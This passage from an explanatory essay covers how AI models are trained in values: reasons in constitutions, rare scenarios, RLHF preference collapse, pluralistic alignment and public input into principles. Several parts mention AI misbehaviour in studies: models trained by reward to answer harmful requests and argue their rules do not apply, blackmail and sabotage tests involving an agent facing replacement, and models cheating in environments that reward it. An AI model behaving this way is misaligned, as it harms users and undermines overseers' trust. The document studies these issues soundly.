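Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) reached a different result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that also shared five rules, including avoiding harm and being honest. The first gave no reasons for the rules. The second told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from a commitment to American interests. For example, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI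 depends on the world trusting American systems.

The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules. In one version, a model earned rewards for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests at first, and to 82% within 60 steps. The models trained on constitutions had reached 60% by then and had caught up by 120 steps. The choice of constitution made little difference.

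Reasons did not prevent policy misuse here either. In 92% of their harmful answers, the trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The version with reasons did so about as often as the versions without them.

The reward explains part of the conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, who did not train their models to break the rules. Every reward for a harmful answer is a contrast case against the rule, and an explanation is unlikely to outweigh thousands of them. But Khursheed and colleagues also found little difference between the constitutions before this training began. On a test of harmful actions by agents, the version with reasons did about as well as the original model, and the other two did somewhat worse. This is only weak evidence in favour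 of giving reasons.

The quality of the reasons may matter more. Li and colleagues wrote substantial explanations for each rule. By contrast, protecting America's reputation is an odd reason not to help someone make a blade. A model trained on that reason might learn that harm is acceptable whenever nobody will blame America. When the team asked the models to explain their choices, the explanations included the reasons they had learned, but a model can give a reason without acting on it.

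Khursheed and colleagues trained a single 20-billion-parameter model once on each constitution, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Li and colleagues used two models, with four training runs for most of their comparisons. On balance, explaining rules probably helps a model apply them in new situations, if the explanations are good and later training does not reward the opposite behavior. There is no good evidence that explanations protect a rule from such rewards. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their own methods to stop a model from cheating in an environment that encourages it.

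### Rare situations

Some of the situations that matter most are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Suppose a certain kind of dilemma comes up once in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of containing an example. But a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would get about a thousand of them.

This is partly why Berberich and Diepold leaned towards realistic simulations. A machine that learned only in the real world would need a very long time to meet enough extreme cases, and it could do serious harm if it experimented with new actions. Language models have made written simulations easy to produce, as Anthropic's tens of thousands of scenarios show.

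It is less clear whether those scenarios are realistic enough. Berberich and Diepold argue that the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, is poor training material. They say that it is extremely improbable, that nothing in it responds to what the bystander does, and that it is already labelled as a moral problem, whereas in real life people usually have to notice that a situation calls for a moral choice. Their example is a bus ride, which becomes a moral matter when an elderly passenger gets on and all the seats are taken.

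The last complaint applies to much training data, including Delphi's short descriptions of questionable acts. The e-mail agent in the tests by Li and colleagues has a harder task, because it finds out about its replacement while working and nobody points out that it could do something wrong. A curator could write training scenarios the same way, with the relevant fact in the middle of a long, dull thread.

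She should also include similar threads in which nothing is wrong. A model trained on thousands of hidden dilemmas might start to see one in every request. If one thread has a junior about to send a client someone else's confidential file, another should have her sending the client his own file.

Simulated scenarios still come from somebody's idea of what could go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did nothing wrong in Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that it could still behave harmfully in situations nobody has tested. They also worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they expect that results may differ at other companies, which use different models and training methods.

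## How one viewpoint comes to dominate

Even with a well-chosen scenario, somebody has to judge which answer is best, and people often disagree. Suppose the firm shows 100 raters two drafts of an e-mail thread. Sixty prefer draft A, in which the senior lets the junior finish, and forty prefer draft B, in which he steps in with the figures. Both choices are reasonable, since some clients do care more about speed, but a model trained on them may write A almost every time.

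### From 60% to 98%

Preference training fits a score, r, to each draft with the formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. For 60% of raters to prefer A, the gap between the scores has to be

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

At this point the split can still be recovered, because 0.405 converts back to 60%. The next step, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, can erase it. Without some other constraint, the model scores highest by writing A every time, however small A's lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a majority of 51% would be enough.

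Developers usually do hold the model back, by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for that answer. If the starting model is neutral between the two drafts, the odds of A are e^(0.405/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, so the trained model writes A 60% of the time, just as the raters would choose. At β = 0.1 they are about 58, and it writes A 98% of the time. The table gives the share of A for three sizes of majority.

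| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Real starting models are rarely neutral, and Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to this. Suppose the starting model has learned from the firm's archive and writes the interruption, B, nine times out of ten. At β = 1, the odds of B after training are 9 × 0.4/0.6, or 6. The model still interrupts 86% of the time, although most raters would prefer that it didn't. If the starting model never writes A, training can't make it do so, however many raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse", in which a model virtually disregards what a minority wants.

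The researchers tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, generating two responses to each prompt. Very often the starting model gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while scores from a model trained on human choices were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer response is usually far less probable. This makes the result harder to apply to viewpoints, because a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, and the opinion can be likely even if any one long wording of it is very improbable.

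Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over different answers. The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y), which recovers the 60% regardless of what the starting model preferred. A model trained this way could produce gibberish, so in practice they apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and the scores by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. Llama's responses also became more than twice as long, and it assigned somewhat lower probability to its own wording, which the researchers treat as a loss of fluency.

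### Whose 60%?

Even scores that match the 60% exactly don't show who prefers A or how much they care. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared pair of scores. A gap of 0.405 between them could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A and changes her mind from day to day, or that 60 juniors always pick A and 40 seniors always pick B. In the second case, a developer might want the model to ask who is writing, but the scores are the same in both. The scores would also be the same if the juniors cared a great deal and the seniors hardly at all.

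Some developers discard the minority's judgments even earlier, by collecting several judgments of each item and keeping only the majority's answer as the label. If all 100 raters judge the same two drafts, the label is A, and the forty dissenting judgments are left out of the training data. Because every label then favors A, no finite gap between the drafts' scores fits best, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Setting β to 1 can't restore the 60–40 split, because the data no longer contains it. Small panels reduce the effect but don't remove it. Five raters drawn at random from this population would produce the label A 68% of the time, although only 60% of the population prefers A.

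*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how such choices affect a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes with an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

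About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. This figure counts any difference, even between a 4 and a 5, so it overstates how often people held opposing views. Individual raters' own judgments also sometimes conflicted, as they rated about a fifth of the answers they found emotionally aware as toxic too.

Some ratings differed by group. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a statistical model of the ratings and probably describe odds, not points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so no group had a single view of an answer.

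The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers about 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. These differences were small but statistically significant across the seven models.

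These results do not show that some groups give better feedback. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard of emotional awareness to everyone. If Black and white raters mean somewhat different things by the term, a model that learned the Black raters' meaning well could score lower as a result. A simpler explanation is that a group which rates most answers favourably identifies fewer faults for a model to correct.

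How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. The table shows how much each method lowered the toxicity score compared with no fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

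Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that filtering it out suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging (second row of the table) did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also merges the minority into a single number. One possible reason is that a dissenter can still shift an average. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have a majority of 5, but their average is 4 when rounded to the nearest point, as the team did. The scale also mattered, as five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than ratings the team had collapsed to agree or disagree.

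The study also measured toxicity, not how well the models represented anyone. A less toxic model may be no better at expressing what the dissenting raters thought. The prompts were all about gender, the models were small, and the participants came from two Western countries, with too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities. The study is good evidence against throwing away ratings, but it doesn't show whether keeping them gives a minority more influence over what the model says.

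In the last comparison, models trained on ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness improved on toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for models trained on toxicity alone. They also gained no more emotional awareness than the other models. Adding a second goal therefore weakened the first, even though the training did not also try to satisfy two groups who disagreed about either goal.

### Narrow answers from many models

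Keeping every rating doesn't help a viewpoint that none of the candidate answers expresses. If both drafts shown to raters come from the same model, they may differ in tone and length but take the same side. Ali and colleagues report that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found much less variation in preferences among 21 leading models than among 15,000 people in five countries. Zhang and her co-authors argue that the usual way of collecting preferences prevents a model from learning some of them at all.

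In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to language models. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. That model is long obsolete, but *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that also found less variety after preference training, both in survey answers and in text that people wrote with a model's help.

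*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed more broadly that different companies' models are converging on the same answers. In its best-known example, researchers asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They called this sameness a long-term risk to human creativity and pluralism.

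Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the claim, partly using 2,150 of the original team's own responses from 43 models. They found one dominant metaphor, the river, in 90% of the responses, and a long tail of rare ones, with weaving in only 3%. With 15 newer models, the river's share was 81%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied.

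Their second criticism is that the original study compared its results with too low a baseline. The study turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, which have a typical similarity of 0.11, but almost any two answers to the same question would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. About 61% of the original study's pairs had exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

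Nobody yet knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

They also dispute the original conclusion that only changes to training can help. Asking a model to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would write, made the responses more varied. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mostly spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already had. A prompt can bring out a rare viewpoint only if the model still retains some of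 it after training.

The comparison with 15,000 people is more relevant here than the metaphor study, which reveals little about moral opinions. A shared preference for river metaphors is harmless, but if the drafts that the firm gets from five suppliers' models all defer to seniority, switching between those suppliers will not give it a different view.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means training a model to represent or serve several legitimate viewpoints instead of one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose a user asks the e-mail model whether a senior should step in when a client is waiting.

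An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, either separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. In this example, the model would explain the case for letting the junior finish and the case for speed.

A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked. The firm's Osaka and Chicago offices could each set it to follow local manners. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of this, in which the model is steered to a single user's values.

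A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of staff favour waiting, the model recommends waiting in 60% of conversations.

The three approaches suit different tasks. Setting out both sides helps a person who is still deciding. Steering is better when the software has to act on one view, since it can send only one e-mail. Matching a distribution is useful for predicting survey results but odd for giving advice, because each user receives a single answer and cannot know that the next user got the opposite one. Of the three, the remedy of Xiao and colleagues is designed to achieve only distribution matching.

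The first form requires someone to define the Overton window, which the *Roadmap* acknowledges may be hard. The model must also be able to tell viewpoints apart. Nie and colleagues tested this with 3,810 short arguments for 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, and found that models systematically overestimated how many different opinions a passage contained. A model with this fault could present one perspective in several wordings as if it were several perspectives. Earlier systems used separate models to represent different communities and another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several defensible answers.

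Steering a model toward a group's views requires examples of what that group thinks. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) generated these examples with Internal Coherence Maximization, the method that Alizadeh and colleagues applied to moral judgments. It guesses a set of mutually consistent answers for each group. They put these guesses in the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it how people in a given country would answer new survey questions. The model was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey. With examples that were equally accurate but less consistent with one another, it scored about eight points lower.

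Predictions improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. In the United States, they improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents. For groups that pretraining text represents poorly, Mahbub and colleagues recommend asking people the questions the model is least certain about, which worked better than asking the same number of randomly chosen questions.

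Their "right" answer was whichever one the largest share of the group had chosen. A model steered this way gives Nigerians the most common view among Nigerians, so it favors the dominant view within each country, just as majority labels do across a whole population. Rewarding coherence may add to the problem by making a group look more united than it is, which could be why independents, whose views are hard to predict from one issue to the next, gained nothing.

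### Training on national surveys

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to supply such examples, a dataset built from the Integrated Values Survey. The survey covers nationally representative samples from 92 countries and territories, 156,658 people in total. The team chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match that country's population by sex, age and education. It kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world.

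Survey answers are too short to train a chatbot on, so for each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote a realistic request and two replies, one in line with the respondent's answers and one against them. For someone who put family above work, the request might be about whether to accept a promotion in another city. A second step expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. This produced about 500,000 examples, each with a request, a preferred reply and a rejected one.

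Agarwal and colleagues trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas about topics such as hierarchy, ambition and planning, and compared the scores with each country's profile in a separate survey of managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%.

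People from three of the countries also compared the trained models with the original. They judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the prompts on which the two models differed most, so ordinary conversations would probably show a smaller difference.

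Yet the five trained models differed far less than the five countries, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. The data does not seem to be the cause, since a simple program could tell which of the five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the synthetic replies, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by guessing. Models trained only to imitate the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, kept 30% of the variation. Preference training therefore accounts for some of the loss, but most of the loss remained without it.

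One possible reason is that all five copies began as the same model, and the π₀ term in the formula with β pulls each of them back towards it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains a model on Indian data and sees its error fall by a quarter could easily overlook how much of the original outlook remains.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried a more direct way to preserve a population's spread of opinion. He used the survey percentages as the training target instead of scores or preferred answers. On one question about education spending, 54% of Americans called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority and 4% something the government should not do. Training penalizes the model for departing from those shares, with the same kind of penalty that made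 the e-mail model match the proportions in its archive.

Jo measured the remaining error by how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, for the model's distribution of answers to match the public's. Training reduced this error from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Adjusting how evenly the original model spread its answers, using one setting for all questions, reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic nearly always improved the model's answers on others, and helped most when opinions on the two topics were linked. For instance, training on questions about politics or COVID improved its answers on trust in institutions.

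As a side effect, the model trained on the opinion surveys did worse on a test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people name, for example, something that people read besides books. That copy did better on general knowledge, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Jo, working alone, used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and larger models may not have these faults. He also matched the public's choices among fixed options, which is much easier than reproducing the range of opinions in a conversation.

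### Views that should not count

A dataset that represents people's views faithfully will include objectionable ones. If a respondent to the values survey thought that bribery was justifiable, or that men had more right to a job than women, *PLURAL* contains replies that argue for that view. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not want to impose their own values on the data, and they leave it to others to decide what to do with these replies.

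Many people would object that a view should not appear in a model's advice just because a certain share of the population holds it. If 40% of raters get a historical date wrong, nobody wants a chatbot that gives the wrong date in 40% of conversations. The same seems true of a belief that some people deserve fewer rights. The objection rests on Gabriel's point that people's existing opinions cannot settle what is right, and it applies to minority views as much as to majority ones. A curator who preserves the opinion of the forty dissenting raters should be able to explain why that opinion deserves to be included.

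One reply is to include only reasonable views, as Overton pluralism does. This works for extreme cases, but what counts as reasonable changes over time, and at one time the abolition of slavery would have been excluded. Using today's standard favors the views most people now find respectable, a bias that pluralism was partly meant to correct.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give a better reply. They want models to be able to represent diverse preferences, as a step towards deciding which ones to act on. They accept that personalisation needs limits, and do not recommend steering a model to "any and all preferences". A model has to be able to describe a view accurately to argue against it well, much as a moderator's model has to recognise abuse. Such a model could tell an employer that many people in some country think men should come first when jobs are scarce, and still refuse to help him favour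 men when sorting applicants.

That reply deals with describing local values, but it doesn't settle what a steerable model should do when a user asks for advice in keeping with them. The trained models' answers moved towards the national profiles on most subjects but hardly at all, on average, on equality between men and women. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may be limiting the change. If so, the original developers had already decided which local values the model could adopt, and the people in those countries had no part in the decision, though some readers will still think the outcome was right.

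A model can also err in the other direction. If it gives every Indian user the average Indian opinion, it is stereotyping, and a woman in Delhi who asks for career advice may not want advice based on that average. Agarwal and colleagues admit that they cannot say where representation ends and stereotyping begins. Asking the user what she values would avoid part of the problem, but she would have to answer more questions.

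In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that no technical method can decide whose values count, because the people involved want different things. A system can work exactly as its developers and customers wish and still disadvantage other people it affects. In the firm, the seniors may have bought the e-mail software that the juniors only have to live with. LaCroix therefore wants institutions in which affected people can contest how a system is set up. On this view, excluding a viewpoint can be justified, but someone must be accountable for the exclusion, and a filter or a majority vote hides who that is.

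A curator can preserve disagreement on some questions and choose a single answer for others. Decent people disagree about whether a senior should step in for an impatient client, so the curator could keep the 60/40 split in the data, along with a record of who gave each answer. Decent people agree that a junior may not send one client another's confidential file, so the curator could give that question a single answer even if some raters saw no harm in it. She has to sort the questions before training begins, and a senior would probably sort some of them differently from a junior.

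## Who should design the scenarios

The curator who sorts the firm's questions will probably write its training threads too, and those threads will cover only the problems she can imagine. AI companies face the same limit with far more users. According to *Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine learning researchers approach ethics, philosophers at these companies, such as Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, have joined the discussion of how human raters should judge answers. The usual criteria are that an answer be helpful, honest and harmless, though OpenAI and DeepMind adopted slightly different versions. Askell and her colleagues said in 2021 that they chose these three criteria because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI. *Desired behaviors* calls this justification circular, presumably because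 "an aligned AI" has no agreed meaning apart from such criteria.

A hospital's chatbot has to learn what to say to a frightened patient from scenarios, because three adjectives are too little guidance. Language models now write many of these scenarios. Anthropic, for example, had Claude draft and revise its advice conversations.

### How a model's outlook enters

A model that writes scenarios picks the situations, invents the people and their motives, and often writes the answers that raters will choose between. Suppose a developer asks a model for 1,000 stories in which a family wants to hide a diagnosis from a patient. If the family is selfish in 950 of them, "tell the patient" will nearly always be the right answer, and careful raters will choose it. The trained system may then treat every such family as selfish, even though no rater believed that.

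OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how much a developer can still shape the scenarios when the public takes part. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. Models wrote the prompts, and OpenAI selected ones where people might disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with four answers, also written by models. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model instructed to apply the company's Model Spec.

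People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets vague rules. Part of the agreement may therefore come from that training, so the figure does not mean that people endorse 80% of the Spec. Using a different model could change the result, and OpenAI leaves this to future research.

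The researchers looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one version, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested them with the ranking model. In the other, a researcher read the participants' comments and proposed changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this. OpenAI adopted some proposals after internal review but did not show the final wording to the participants.

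OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so it affects training. But the project measured how well people agreed with a document, not whether the changes improved a trained model.

### Ethicists scoring cases

An older proposal is to have ethicists design the scenarios. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that ethicists often agree about particular cases, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Their program derives a rule from the cases on which ethicists agree.

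In their example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist scores how well each option satisfies certain duties and says which option is better. If the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving him in control scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the second pair of scores from the first gives 2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy, and in this case the car should take over. If he has left his lane to avoid an object, the options differ only on autonomy, and the car should leave him in control.

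The program starts with a rule that accepts every choice and tightens it until it fits all the verdicts. After four cases, the rule preferred an action that met any one of these conditions:

- it does better at staying in the lane by at least 1;
- it does better at preventing a collision by at least 1;
- it does worse by no more than 1 on the lane and on autonomy, and by no more than 3 on preventing harm to people.

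Anderson and Anderson's sixth case shows why the first four cases were not enough. A person is in front of the car, and the driver has not braked. Taking control scores 2 points better on preventing harm, 2 points worse on autonomy, and the same on the other duties. Under the rule from the first four cases, the driver would stay in control, because only that option meets the third condition. If the ethicist had given taking control one extra point for preventing a collision, both options would have satisfied the rule, so it would not have determined which to take. The scores, which the ethicist also chooses, can therefore matter as much as the verdicts.

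When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find what distinguishes them. Any curator could use this check. At the firm, it could have forced someone to mention that one senior knew the client and the other did not.

Anderson and Anderson report checking the resulting principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", in which ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the program learned what ethicists think, but it isn't evidence of what people outside the profession think. The method also predates today's chatbots, and scoring thousands of open-ended conversations by hand would take a very long time.

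### Discussion among people at risk

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) began with people whom AI systems have often served badly. The Google DeepMind team recruited 44 Americans from four groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Four experts for each group, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, listed themes in abusive speech, such as hints that Latino people are in the country illegally.

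A 70-billion-parameter model then wrote hundreds of conversations on each theme, playing both the chatbot and a user trying to provoke an offensive answer. For each session, the researchers picked six to ten conversations that were neither harmless nor plainly abusive. Participants first rated these on their own and then discussed them in eight 90-minute focus groups. The researchers turned the discussions into a set of rules, had community experts review it, and compared it with three sets by AI developers. They did not train a model on the rules.

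Discussion can reveal reasons that a vote would miss, and participants may understand their own views better after hearing other people's. But it is also slow and expensive. The sessions covered only a few dozen conversations, and payments to participants came to $6,600, at $150 each, before the cost of experts and moderators. The choice of conversations also limited the rules, because a participant whose main worry was poor medical advice in Spanish would have had little reason to mention it in a session about insults.

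### Principles from a public vote

Only one of these proposals has had a controlled test in trained models. It builds on Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to choose between pairs of answers. The model's choices replace human ratings in preference training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write the principles instead. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, ran the experiment in 2023.

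A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates and anything hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

A simple vote would have favoured the larger camp. The team instead used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B, and gave each statement s the score

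score(s) = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants and group B contains the rest. A statement supported by everyone in A and 70% of B has 90% support overall but scores only 0.70. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring only partly answers this objection, because it protects the smaller of two large groups but not a minority spread across both. The organisers also set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

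Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally in mathematics and general knowledge. The public model showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test, including disability, which the public constitution mentioned specifically. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On another score the models differed by 22 points, which predicts that one would win 53% of comparisons. But the paper labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

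On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group than the other model's were. The public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because participants had asked for an impartial chatbot. So asking people what a chatbot should say can give a different result from asking what they think. But the public model was more willing to answer questions of fact. When someone asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

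In the experiment, the public chose the principles, but both models trained on the same harmlessness prompts, which nobody had adapted to the public's concerns. Huang and colleagues suggest that tailored prompts might have worked better. They did not measure whether either model followed any particular principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The participants also did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict.

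Later work has extended the idea. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a framework any group could use to shape an open model. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes drawing principles from people's general statements about values and their reasons for preferring one answer over another.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the public's principles are too vague to guide a model. Their examples include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

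In one study, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. It tried to get past slogans such as "pro-choice" and find out what each person would pay attention to when answering, which it recorded on a "values card". One card was about whether the AI could help the user find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which was wiser in a given situation. Their answers form a "moral graph", which links each card to any that people considered wiser.

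About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value was not ranked highest. Cards from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand. This is an appealing way to find relevant experience, but the results concern people's satisfaction with the process, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. A language model also worded the cards, and people may accept a fluent version of their opinion that differs slightly from what they meant.

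### Consulting religious and philosophical groups

Anthropic has sought advice from people outside the field, meeting around 15 religious thinkers in late March 2026. Scientific American reports that the aim was to learn from old traditions of moral reasoning without making the chatbot pious. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* says the topics included how to respond to grieving or at-risk users.

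By May, Anthropic had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). It planned to meet legal scholars and psychologists next. Business Today's *Anthropic brought a Hindu monk to San Francisco* mentions Catholic, evangelical, Jewish, Sikh and African philosophical traditions. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* notes that most leading laboratories hold no such meetings, although all of them shape how their models behave.

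Anthropic says these conversations might inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviours it tests. In one, scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, which led the company to test a tool that gave Claude a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used it just before important actions, and misconduct fell markedly in several internal tests. Anthropic gave no figures and did not yet know whether the reminder or the pause caused the drop. The tool helps a model during a task and does not supply new training scenarios.

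AI companies have good reason to seek outside advice. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican that every leading laboratory works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. But advisers who cannot overrule the company do little to remove that conflict. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values* cites a New York Times report that the company also wanted to persuade participants to take seriously the possibility that AI systems are conscious, so participants were hearing Anthropic's views as well as giving their own. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told the newspaper that religious language can also help technology companies attract attention and investment.

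Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports an anthropologist's warning that using religion this way can favour some traditions and distort others. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. An average would avoid choosing one tradition, but somebody has to set the weights. The average also gives no usable answer when half of people would tell a patient the truth and the other half would tell his family first.

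### What philosophers and engineers miss

Even within one project, people from different fields may use the same word to mean different things. Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, gives the example of "autonomy". To many philosophers it means governing oneself by one's own principles, while engineers usually mean doing a task without supervision. In GenEth, it means that the car does not interfere with the driver.

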